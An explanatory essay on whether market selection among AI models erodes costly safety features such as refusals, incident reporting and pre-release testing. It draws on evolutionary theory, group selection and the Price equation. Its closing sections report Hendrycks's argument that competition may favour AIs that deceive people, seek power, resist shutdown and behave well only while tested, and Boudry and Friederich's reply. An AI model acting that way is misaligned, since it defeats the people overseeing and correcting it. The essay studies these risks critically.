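# Market selection and the survival of costly safety features in AI models

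## How a market selects among AI models, and which safety features are costly

Companies that develop AI models usually build in safety features. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a weapon, or a developer may hold back a new model while staff check it for dangerous behaviour. Some safety features help the customer who pays for the model, but others mainly protect people who never bought it, while the company or user who keeps the feature loses money, speed, customers or reputation. Whether these costly features last depends on competition, because buyers choose among models, developers copy what sells, and a cheaper, less careful product may do better than a careful one.

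### Lewontin's conditions

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. A population evolves while its members differ from one another (variation), those with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success), and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (inheritance). Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he allowed that cultural transmission would work as well as genes. He also held that selection does not require scarce resources. When two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, selection still takes place if one strain divides faster, because that strain makes up a growing share of the population.

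This description also applies to things that aren't alive. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies it to car designs. Engines and bodies vary, manufacturers work from earlier blueprints, and reliable or economical cars sell more. In the AI market, models and their developers' practices vary. A careful variant is a version of a model, or of a developer's practice, that has a costly safety feature, and a less careful variant is a version that lacks it. Copying takes the place of inheritance, and adoption share, the fraction of users, deployments or copies that a variant has, takes the place of reproductive success.

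AI models fit the Darwinian account only loosely in places. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) mentions Lamarckian inheritance, in which later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. People also do much of the selecting. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that humans will, at least initially, decide which systems get computing resources and therefore which lineages grow. Scholars dispute how much Darwinian reasoning can explain under those circumstances, but the three conditions are enough to describe a market in which some variants gain share and others lose it.

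Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated market selection among AI agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents, all running the same language model, solved arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Agents earned currency for each answer, and those that went bankrupt dropped out. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one, using a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

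In one version of the market, agents paid a heavy fine for wrong answers and nothing for long ones. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, agents paid for every token (the word fragments that language models write in) and wrong answers carried no fine. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, and the surviving prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback. The researchers also ran a version without payments and removed agents at random. Accuracy in that version drifted up to 67%, so rewording the prompts cannot explain the collapse under the token charge.

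Although no rule penalised accuracy, it collapsed because agents that wrote out their working got more answers right, and the charge on tokens eliminated that working. A safety feature that uses time or computing power could disappear the same way, even if no buyer objected to it. But the experiment was far from a real market. It used one model and one kind of task, and its token market paid as much for a wrong sum as for a right one. Most customers would notice wrong sums. Pilgrim and colleagues accept this for tasks that someone checks, but add that in other fields nobody can or does check the output.

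### Three routes of copying

Variants spread through the AI market by three routes: users switch models, developers imitate rivals, and third parties copy published models.

Customer switching is the most familiar way a market selects among AI models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars. He also estimated traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many different models. Closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) from four leading US developers handled 64% of that traffic in January 2025 and 23% in July 2026. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy. Elsewhere, customers who switch lose their conversation history and must rebuild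 the connections between the model and other software.

Imitation changes what developers offer. After DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model that anyone could download in January 2025, US companies including OpenAI and Google released downloadable models of their own, which Taboga reads as partly a response. Changes in safety practices can spread the same way. If one company shortens its testing and gains customers, its rivals have a reason to shorten theirs. This is called payoff-biased imitation, meaning that the better a competitor is doing, the more likely others are to copy it.

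A developer can also imitate a rival's model directly by training on its answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The claims remain contested. Taboga doubts that distillation transfers everything of value, since a model trained on another's answers does not learn how the other recovers from its own mistakes. A developer who distills a model can presumably also leave its refusals out of the training data.

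The copying of published models comes closest to biological inheritance. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can copy, run and alter it. An altered or repackaged version is called a derivative model. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) followed about 1,500 open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Over the same period, the share based on Meta's Llama models rose to 44% and then fell to 11%. Lambert and Brand found that models differed much less in performance than in adoption. They attribute this to users of open models picking the best one by default, which can turn a slight lead in quality into a large lead in copies. The same mechanism would work against a safety feature that makes a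 model slightly less useful.

### Who pays and who gains

A safety-costly feature burdens whoever keeps it and mainly protects others. That protection is close to what economists call a public good, which benefits everyone in a group whether or not they paid for it. A free rider enjoys the good without paying any of its cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains the reasoning behind free riding. If others produce the good, I receive it without contributing, and if they do not, my contribution alone will not produce it, so I am better off keeping my money either way. When many people reason like this, the good may never appear, even though they would all have preferred to pay and have it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the argument to AI companies, each of which gains when others invest in safety and would rather leave the expense to them.

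A contribution can mean giving something up, such as staff time, or holding back from something profitable. The four cases below include both.

| Feature | Who pays | Who gains | Can a buyer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | The developer, which loses users who wanted an answer | People whom the answer could have helped someone to harm | Yes, but the user who meets a refusal may take it for a defect |
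| Reporting incidents | The company that reports, in reputation and legal exposure | Other developers and the public, who can guard against the same failure | Partly: a company that stays silent looks like one that had no incidents |
| Delaying release for testing | The developer, which loses sales and time | The public, and buyers too where testing finds ordinary errors | The delay is visible, the quality of the testing seldom is |
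| Restraint by AI agents that share a resource | The user whose agent takes less | Everyone else who draws on the resource | The user sees the smaller take, but hardly ever the shortage it helped to avoid |

The last case is a version of the tragedy of the commons, in which users with free access to a shared resource exhaust it. This could happen with AI agents that draw on the same limited computing capacity or the same stock of goods.

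Writers on AI policy have focused most on delay. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that postpones a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) described how this can spread. If one company saves time by spending less on safety, it gains ground on its rivals, which gives them a reason to make the same cut. All of them may end up in roughly their original positions, with riskier products. The argument holds only if being first is a real advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that in some industries latecomers do better.

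Reliability is different because a model that makes fewer errors saves money for the firm that buys it, which gives the firm a reason to pay more for it. The benefit that goes to whoever pays for a safety feature is called the private safety benefit, and the free-rider argument does not apply to it. Many features have both private and public benefits. Askell and colleagues use the example of car brakes, where a fault endangers both the driver, who would pay to avoid it, and pedestrians, who have no say in the purchase. The researchers expect companies to invest too little in protecting pedestrians.

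Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, mathematically models companies' private incentives to invest in safety. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. Each firm bears the damage from its own chatbot's mistakes, so each pays for safety training, and competition generally pushes their spending above the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit. The provider, however, may spend too little because it does not collect the full value of the safety it creates. In the main analysis, accidents cost only the firm that deploys the model, but Tsoy finds similar results when the provider is liable. In both cases the cost falls on a company that can pay for more safety, and he leaves out catastrophic risks. His result therefore supports optimism about mistakes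 whose costs fall on the buyer or the provider, but provides little evidence about refusals that protect strangers.

Even a safety feature that benefits the buyer gives a model no market advantage if the buyer cannot detect the benefit. Askell and colleagues compare AI systems to aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge. Customers who cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one will not pay more for the safe one. They may learn the difference later from accidents, but that is too late if the harm is irreversible.

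### How a small disadvantage compounds

Suppose a careful and a less careful variant each start with half of the market, and the less careful one grows 5% faster in every period. After t periods, it has 1.05^t users for every user of the careful variant, or about 2.65 after 20 periods. The careful variant's share is then 1 / (1 + 1.05^t), which is about 38% after 10 periods, 27% after 20 and 8% after 50. Larger differences in growth shrink the share much faster. Lewontin described a plant in which one type of pollen outcompetes another by 2.7 to 1, and calculated that the losing type would become ten times rarer in little more than two generations.

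The careful variant may gain users the whole time. Only its share has to fall, as with the slower bacteria in plentiful broth. The US developers in Taboga's figures handled nearly forty times as much traffic in July 2026 as in January 2025, although their share had dropped by almost two thirds. (Those figures do not sort models by how careful they are, so they illustrate the arithmetic and are no evidence about safety.)

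The calculation assumes a constant disadvantage, but real ones vary. The US developers' share on OpenRouter fell by two percentage points in the year to January 2026 and then by 39 points in six months. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that new models gain users quickly and level off within weeks. Some take users from rivals, while others mostly attract people new to the market. On this evidence, a single less careful release would give its developer a burst of growth, and the steady 5% would require a succession of such releases.

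The calculation also assumes that every user can switch at any time. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of the applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that most firms concentrate on one model. They also recorded frequent changes among the leading models, so a firm with a single supplier may still replace it. If half of all users never switched, and those users were split evenly between the variants, the careful variant's share of a fixed-size market would be about 39% after 20 periods and could never fall below 25%.

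It is also uncertain how many users a lower price attracts. *State of AI* (2026) associates a 10% lower price with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, but it compares different models, and the expensive ones may be better. Demirer and colleagues estimated the short-run response directly and found that a 10% price cut raised use by slightly more than 10%. The saving from dropping a safety feature could therefore matter a good deal to some buyers.

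Finally, the example leaves out any reaction from buyers or lawmakers. It also leaves out group selection, in which groups of careful users would outgrow other groups. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, have not abandoned safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. In the example, a penalty that removed the less careful variant's 5% advantage would immediately stop the careful variant's share from falling. It would not restore the share already lost, so a penalty introduced after 20 periods would leave the careful variant at 27%.

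## When group selection can preserve a costly feature

In the example of a 5% disadvantage, all users were in a single market, and the careful variant lost share in every period. Biologists face the same puzzle with altruism, which they define as behaviour that reduces the number of offspring an animal leaves and increases the number that others leave. Natural selection should eliminate altruism, yet sterile ants raise their queen's young, and many birds and mammals give alarm calls that help their neighbours at some risk to themselves. Group selection is one proposed explanation. Altruists leave fewer offspring than their selfish neighbours, but groups with many altruists may grow so much faster than other groups that altruism spreads anyway.

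The main objection to group selection is that free riders out-reproduce altruists within each group, a problem the biologist Richard Dawkins named "subversion from within", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*. Making the help more valuable does not solve this, because free riders receive it too. Even a group of only altruists is at risk, since one selfish mutant or immigrant is enough to start the altruists' decline.

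### The history of a disputed idea

The British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards made the best-known case for group selection in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). He argued that animals use social behaviour to limit their own numbers, which keeps a population from exhausting its food. Such restraint helps the group and not the individual, so he concluded that it must have evolved by group selection. (AI agents that hold back from a shared resource would show the same kind of restraint.)

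John Maynard Smith's *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964) considers how likely group selection is to preserve a costly trait. He imagined mice living in haystacks, where a single fertilised female founds each colony and her descendants breed there until they disperse. Docile mice do worse than aggressive ones within a haystack, but colonies of docile mice do better as a whole. Maynard Smith assumed that if even one of the founding genes was aggressive, its copies would completely replace the docile gene before the mice left. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 9*, part of a series defending group selection, objects that this gives the docile gene the largest possible disadvantage. A milder disadvantage would leave some docile mice in the mixed haystacks.

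In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), George C. Williams also argued, on grounds of simplicity, that biologists should not credit a trait to selection among groups when selection among individuals explains it equally well. According to *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026), a review of 94 studies, group selection then seemed to require small groups, little migration, close relatedness within groups, and whole groups that died out or multiplied at different rates, a combination most biologists thought rare. However, *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* reports that microbiologists often still use the older reasoning, explaining cooperation by pointing out that cooperative groups are fitter and overlooking what cooperators lose within those groups.

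Hamilton (1964) had offered a different explanation in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*. He wrote an individual's fitness as the sum of a basic unit, the effect of its own genes and the effects of its neighbours' genes. Relatives tend to share genes, so a gene that makes its carrier help relatives often helps other copies of itself. Helping can spread when r × b > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness. Brothers have a relatedness of 1/2 and cousins 1/8, so helping can spread when the benefit is more than twice the cost for a brother, or more than eight times the cost for a cousin.

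In an interview with Web of Stories, Maynard Smith remembered discussing both theories with three colleagues in Oxford. They agreed that Wynne-Edwards was interesting but wrong and that Hamilton was right, and they coined the term "kin selection" to distinguish the two ideas.

In the early 1970s, George Price published an equation that splits evolutionary change into parts and works for groups as well as individuals. Prosocial World (2022) quotes Hamilton's later remark that a group-level extension of the equation had given him a far better understanding of group selection than before.

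Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson built on this work in *Unto Others* (1998), which argued that biologists had been wrong to reject group selection. In the modern version, multilevel selection, selection can act within and between groups at the same time, possibly in opposite directions. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism called support for the revival "still probably a minority view".

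### Two groups of adopters

Suppose 200 adopters of AI models form two groups of 100. In group A, 80% use the careful variant, and in group B, 20% do. Let x be the share of a group that uses the careful variant. In each period, the number of adopters using the less careful variant is multiplied by 1 + x, and the number using the careful variant by 1 + x − 0.1.

Each careful adopter therefore adds 0.01 to the growth factor of each of the 100 members of its group, including itself, for a total benefit of 1. The feature also subtracts 0.1 from the adopter's own growth factor. Dropping it would raise that factor by a net 0.09, so everyone has a reason to free-ride.

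| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful adopters at the start | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Less careful adopters at the start | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Growth factor, careful | 1.7 | 1.1 | |
| Growth factor, less careful | 1.8 | 1.2 | |
| Careful adopters after one period | 136 | 22 | 158 |
| Less careful adopters after one period | 36 | 96 | 132 |
| Careful share after one period | 79.1% | 18.6% | 54.5% |

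The careful share falls in both groups but rises overall, from 50% to 54.5%. This happens because most careful adopters are in group A, which grows by 72% while group B grows by 18%. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. If both groups had started at 50%, they would have grown at the same rate, and the careful share would have fallen to 48.3% in each. The two cases have the same costs and benefits and differ only in how adopters are sorted into groups.

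The two-level Price equation separates the opposing effects:

Δp = Cov(W_g, p_g) / W + E(W_g × Δp_g) / W

- Δp is the change in the careful share of the whole population.
- p_g is the careful share of group g at the start, and Δp_g is the change in that share over the period.
- W_g is the growth factor of group g as a whole, and W is the average growth factor of the population.
- Cov is the covariance, which is positive when groups with more careful adopters grow faster.
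- E is the average over groups, weighted by their size at the start.

The covariance part of the equation is the between-group term. Group A's careful share is 0.3 above the average, and its growth factor, 1.72, is 0.27 above the average of 1.45. Group B is below average by the same amounts. The covariance is therefore 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.081, and dividing by 1.45 gives +0.056. The rest of the equation is the within-group term. Multiplying each group's loss of careful share by its growth factor gives −0.016 for both groups, and dividing by 1.45 gives −0.011. The two terms add up to a rise of about 0.045 in the overall careful share.

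A positive between-group term does not prove that group selection took place. Martins and Nomura stress that the causal meaning of the terms depends on the process that produced the numbers. Suppose the careful variant made fewer errors, so that its users grew by 10% whatever their neighbours did, while other users did not grow. Group A would then grow by 8% and group B by 2%, giving a between-group term of +0.009, although no adopter affected any other. The feature would be spreading because of its private safety benefit. The same explanation could account for data showing that careful industries grow faster than careless ones.

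### Benefit, assortment and cost

To generalise the example, let b be the total benefit that a careful adopter gives its group and c the cost it pays. The growth factors are then 1 + bx − c for the careful variant and 1 + bx for the less careful one. The careful variant gains share overall when its average growth factor is higher.

That depends on the company each kind of adopter keeps. In the example, 80 of the 100 careful adopters belong to a group with a careful share of 0.8, and the other 20 to a group with a share of 0.2. On average, a careful adopter's group has a careful share of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. For less careful adopters the figure is 0.32. The difference, 0.36, measures assortment, the degree to which carriers of a feature interact with one another more than chance would produce. Careful adopters gain b × 0.36 from their better company and lose c. The general condition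 is therefore:

benefit × assortment > cost

Here the benefit times the assortment (1 × 0.36) is greater than the cost (0.1), so the careful share rises. When both groups start at 50%, assortment is zero and no benefit is large enough to make up for the cost.

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with assortment in place of relatedness. Assortment can come from family ties, but also from users choosing services that suit their attitude to risk, or from an employer picking one model for all its staff. In randomly formed groups of n adopters, assortment averages only 1/n, entirely because each careful adopter counts as a member of its own group. For groups of 100 this is 0.01, far too low in the example. For groups of five it is 0.2, which is enough, but keeping the feature is then no longer a sacrifice. Each careful adopter gets back a fifth of the benefit it creates, which is more than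 the feature costs.

### Why the gain fades

If the two groups simply continue to grow, the careful variant's success is temporary. Its overall share rises to about 69% after seven periods, then falls, dropping below the original 50% after 23. By then almost every adopter belongs to group A, so differences between the groups do little to favour the careful variant, while the less careful variant keeps gaining within group A.

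Re-forming the groups can prevent this if careful adopters come together again. If some process restored assortment to 0.36 at the start of every period, the careful share would reach 96% after 20 periods. Random mixing would have the opposite effect because it would lower assortment to about 0.01 in groups of 100.

Keeping less careful variants out of a group can also preserve the feature, but the exclusion has to be strict. Suppose a group of 99 careful adopters admits one less careful adopter. The newcomer's variant grows about 5% faster than the careful one at first and makes up half the group after roughly 80 periods. Movement between groups harms the careful variant more quickly. If 24 randomly chosen members of group A changed places with 24 from group B before the first period, assortment would fall just below 0.1, and the careful share would no longer rise.

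A group must also be able to expand. If groups A and B each had room for only 100 adopters, group A could not gain a larger share of the population by growing faster. The overall careful share would be the simple average of 79.1% and 18.6%, or 48.9%, which is lower than at the start. Biologists call a related problem the cancellation effect. Helpers make their neighbours more productive, but the advantage disappears if the extra offspring compete with one another for the same space. *The cancellation effect at the group level* describes the same effect for whole groups and predicts it wherever groups compete only with their neighbours.

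### Many groups, and the dispute over kin selection

*Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) models a population divided into many groups. At each step one individual reproduces, and individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to be chosen. The offspring usually joins its parent's group but occasionally migrates. When a group exceeds its maximum size, it may split in two, and a randomly chosen group then dies out to make room. If it does not split, one of its members dies. Cooperators reproduce more slowly than their selfish neighbours, but groups of cooperators fill up and split sooner.

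Traulsen and Nowak asked when a single cooperator has a better chance of taking over the whole population than a mutant whose trait makes no difference. For weak selection, rare splitting, and large numbers of large groups, the condition is:

b / c > 1 + N / m + z

N is the maximum group size, m is the number of groups, and z is the number of migrants each time a group splits. Small, numerous and isolated groups favour cooperation. With 50 groups of 100 and no migration, the benefit must be more than three times the cost. Each additional migrant per split raises that multiple by one. With 20 groups of 1,000, the benefit must be more than 51 times the cost even without migration. Small groups also maintained more cooperation in a simulation of users who copy successful AI agents.

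Real markets have more than two variants. *Multilevel selection in multitype populations* sets up a similar model for any number of types and allows strong selection.

Traulsen and Nowak regarded group selection as a distinct process, at work from the first cells to "the economics of nations", and challenged supporters of kin selection to derive their result. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) derived it exactly in *Group selection and kin selection*. They observed that splitting and migration are so rare in the model that one lineage has time to take over each group before either occurs. All members of a group then descend from a single recent ancestor, so relatedness within groups is as high as it can be. A second model, in which all adults reproduce at once and then die, and groups split every generation, gave the same condition with a different formula for the number of migrants.

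Lehmann and colleagues concluded that group selection and kin selection are two descriptions of one process, and that presenting them as different mechanisms only causes confusion. They also found that cooperation succeeded in both models because groups competed across the entire population, so related neighbours did not have to compete with one another for space.

Many researchers accept the mathematics but not the whole conclusion. Martins and Nomura reviewed 68 studies that discussed whether the two accounts are equivalent. Twelve accepted equivalence without reservation, three rejected it, and 53 took a qualified position. Most of those 53 held that equivalence depends on the case or the assumptions, while 14 accepted that the formulas match but denied that they explain the same thing. A single author classified all the studies, so another reader might have classified some differently.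 The disagreement matters little for costly safety features, because in the two-group example both accounts give the condition that benefit times assortment must exceed cost.

### What could serve as a group in the AI market

This condition applies to AI only by analogy, and any values for the benefit, assortment and cost of a real safety feature would be guesses. We can still ask whether a proposed group bears the harm its members cause, and how easily less careful variants can enter it.

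Only benefits that stay within a group help it outgrow others. In the two-group example, all of the benefit stayed inside. If part of it had instead gone equally to everyone in both groups, that part would have sped up everyone's growth without raising the careful variant's share. With an assortment of 0.36 and a cost of 0.1, at least 28% of the benefit would have to stay within the group for that share to rise. A refusal that protects a stranger on another continent could easily keep less than that within the group.

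In a regulated sector such as health care, hospitals bear some of the harm that other hospitals cause. If one hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients may stop trusting chatbots at all of them, and the regulator may tighten the rules for everyone. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* calls this a shared fate, meaning that each member's success depends on the group's, and argues that it encourages cooperation whether or not the members understand why. A licensing rule can also keep less careful variants out. But if the regulator enforces that rule perfectly, the careful variant keeps the whole sector whether or not the sector outgrows others. Enforcement would then preserve the feature, and group selection could at most help explain why other sectors adopted similar rules.

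When the group is a country, how much of the harm stays within it depends on what the safety feature prevents. Fraud aimed at local consumers mostly hurts people at home, whereas a model that helps with cyberattacks may hurt people anywhere. Governments can regulate companies that sell within their borders, but they have a much harder time stopping residents from downloading an open-weight model published abroad.

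Jurisdictions also have trouble expanding. A country with careful AI companies does not normally gain buyers from its neighbours, so it resembles the groups with room for only 100 adopters. Its rules could spread if other governments copied them. That would fit a version of multilevel selection in which researchers count successful groups instead of the individuals within them. But those governments would first have to notice that the careful country was doing better and attribute this to its safety rules, which is difficult when the main benefit is avoiding an accident.

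The operator of an app store can reject or remove careless products, so it has more control over entry than most governments do, although users can often reach the same chatbot through a website. The operator has a clear interest in keeping out apps that cheat their users, but much less reason to keep out apps that help users harm someone else. App stores are also poorly suited to meeting Traulsen and Nowak's condition, because there are few of them and each carries many products. A developer that offers the same model in every store also removes much of the difference between stores that group selection would depend on.

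If every customer of an AI developer uses the same model, assortment is at its maximum of 1, and group selection can preserve a costly feature as long as its benefit to the group exceeds its cost. The developer also decides which variants its customers can use. However, the benefit of a safety feature may go to people outside the group. A model's refusal to help with a crime against a stranger does little for the firm's other customers, unless a scandal would make the service worse for them.

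The firm's customers seem more promising as a group when their AI agents share something, such as computing capacity that the developer reserves for its own customers. If each agent limits what it takes, the whole service runs faster, which could attract users from rivals. But if outsiders can draw on the same capacity, a customer can switch to a rival's agent that takes more and still benefit because the remaining customers' agents take less.

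Another possible group is an association of developers that shares incident reports only with members who contribute their own. Bodies in some older industries acted as groups in roughly this way. Developers would have to report their own failures to learn from those of others, so free riders would miss the technical lessons. But if better reporting made the public trust AI products more, developers who reported nothing would benefit from that trust too.

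## Does natural selection describe the AI market?

A market can meet Lewontin's conditions without resembling evolution in the wild. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, thinks the resemblance is close enough to be dangerous. He argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will probably produce AIs that deceive people, seek power and resist shutdown. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), comparing AI developers to dog breeders, who decide which animals reproduce. If the comparison holds, the people who choose which AIs to copy might also choose to keep costly safety features.

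### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because companies and armies must adopt whatever works best or lose to rivals that do. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An AI that takes over a worker's job counts as selfish in this sense, even if it has no concept of a human.

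Even if some developers build AIs that put people first, Hendrycks expects others to build AIs that do not, and he expects the second kind to win. His main reason is that constraints remove options. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when that is useful.

Suppose two agents earn the same on 99 tasks out of 100, but on the remaining task the less constrained agent takes an illegal shortcut that earns six times the normal amount. That agent earns 5% more overall. If earnings determine growth, this is the same advantage that cut the careful variant's share from 50% to 27% in 20 periods. A one-in-ten chance of a fine equal to the earnings from 50 ordinary tasks would cancel the advantage on average.

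Hendrycks also argues that competition has been eroding safety for decades. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Developers have since moved to deep learning, in which a program learns from data or from its own play, and even its makers cannot fully explain its decisions. But this history is weak evidence about whether costly safety features survive, because deep learning programs could do things that Deep Blue could not. Developers were not choosing between safer and less safe versions of the same product.

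His prediction about human oversight is more relevant. A company that gives work to an AI will check the results carefully at first. After months without a serious mistake, the checks look like a waste of money, and a company that drops them can undercut one that keeps them.

### Would AIs have reasons to cooperate with people?

Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms that lead animals to help one another would also protect humans from advanced AIs. One is reciprocity, in which an animal may help another that is likely to return the favour, or help in order to gain a good reputation. Hendrycks thinks reciprocity would protect people only while they have something to offer. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens, and an AI far more capable than any human might have just as little to gain from us.

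Kin selection looks even less promising to him. It would lead AIs to favour other AIs, because they may have much information in common with one another, while humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Group selection could favour groups that include both humans and AIs, but only if the humans made those groups more effective; otherwise, all-AI groups would do better. Groups that cooperate well internally can also compete viciously with one another, as chimpanzee troops do.

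Some people hope that very intelligent AIs would work out for themselves that harming humans is wrong. Hendrycks replies that this hope relies on three assumptions: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs will act on them. He considers it reckless to stake humanity's future on all three being true.

These objections concern AIs that no longer need people. In today's market, people and companies do the adopting and copying. Hendrycks's objection to group selection does not affect the two-group example, because the careful adopters helped other adopters in their group and the AI models had no interests of their own. Developers can also reciprocate with one another, for example by sharing incident reports through an association.

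### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks proposes several safeguards and says that none is sufficient alone. Developers could train an AI to weigh different moral views through a simulated parliament, so that it does not take any single view to an extreme. They could add a separate module, called an artificial conscience, that blocks harmful actions. They could also build tools to search a model's inner workings for deceptive plans, because tests of behaviour alone might fail if an AI behaves well only while being tested. Volkswagen's software similarly reduced its cars' emissions during official tests.

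He also suggests that AIs and humans form a "Leviathan", a coalition that would stop any one AI from seizing power. This would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, or if the AIs in the coalition turned against people. Governments could approve AI systems before release, as they do aircraft, and sign treaties to limit the most dangerous uses. Hendrycks opposes giving AIs rights for the next several decades because rights would restrict people's power to decide which AIs survive. He urges companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to end the competitive pressure itself.

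Many of these remedies are subject to the same competitive pressure they are meant to counter. An artificial conscience that blocks profitable actions is itself a costly safety feature, and a rival developer can leave it out. Regulation and agreements between developers are different because they can change which models succeed.

### Breeders and dogs

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but regard them as a bare minimum. They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. The degree depends on factors such as how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects on success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, since some spread more than others but few mutate.

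AI development differs from textbook natural selection in several ways. Engineers can redesign large parts of a system at once, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps. Features also pass from one company's products to another's, which makes lines of descent harder to trace. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection applies less well to AI development as a result.

However, sideways copying does not obviously help costly safety features. Boudry and Friederich note that bacteria often exchange genes sideways, yet natural selection plainly works on them. Whether copying spreads safety features depends on what the developer wants, because a developer can imitate a rival's coding abilities without its refusals, or adopt a rival's safety test without the rest of the product.

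Boudry and Friederich argue that the most important difference is that people with foresight do the selecting. They compare this to domestication, in which humans control an animal's reproduction. Owners often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it produces the opposite of selfishness. AI models are similar, because GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 outcompeting its rivals in the wild. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions partway through his argument. He shows that AIs undergo selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, then predicts traits that only blind selection tends to produce.

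*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives some support to the comparison with breeding. It identifies gradient descent as the most prominent selection pressure on today's most powerful AI systems. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model to improve its score on a training objective that developers choose. But AI agents can also change quickly through new prompts, and interaction with other adaptive agents could strengthen the selection pressure on them. Developers have less control over changes after release.

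Hendrycks anticipated the comparison in an appendix. He argues that people who are nominally in control often have little real choice. In one of his examples, a country's leaders expect certain defeat unless they give their AI weapons more autonomy, so they may do it despite a 10% chance of losing control of the weapons. If competition determines what people select, he sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection.

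An intelligent AI might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI would do this, but object that the argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, AIs would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without their designers noticing and reacting. They do not rule out other ways a deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe.

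They are less troubled than Hendrycks by developers' poor understanding of their own models, because breeders achieved a great deal before anyone knew what DNA was. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since breeders who didn't understand the genetics of their crops sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

### Whom the breeder protects

Boudry and Friederich warn that a domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill while keeping full control over which ones it copied. Boudry (2025) adds in *The Selfish Machine*, a summary of the paper for general readers, that a country may want robots that kill whomever it chooses, but not robots that kill their makers.

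Breeders select for what they themselves want, and companies buying AI models do the same. Their foresight can preserve safety features that benefit them, but it won't necessarily preserve features that protect only other people. For example, a travel company may reject a chatbot that misleads its customers but still see little reason to pay for refusals that protect strangers from fraud.

Foresight can even speed up the loss of a costly feature. A developer can remove refusals before losing any customers if it expects them to drive users away, whereas blind selection can act only once a variant without the feature happens to appear.

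Boudry argues that the market favours friendly, cooperative AIs, citing how quickly companies correct chatbots that encourage suicide. In that case, the user is the one at risk, and the publicity hurts the company. He also mentions that some models have become so cautious that consumers find them boring. This is evidence against his view, because bored users may switch to a less careful model.

Boudry and Friederich recognise that competition can lead to results that no company intended, but they argue that competitive industries can still become safer when customers, regulators and courts reward safety. They cite aviation and nuclear power as examples. When a product harms people who aren't customers, most of the pressure to make it safer has to come from regulators and courts. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than either industry because it has so many uses,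 each of which can go wrong in different ways.

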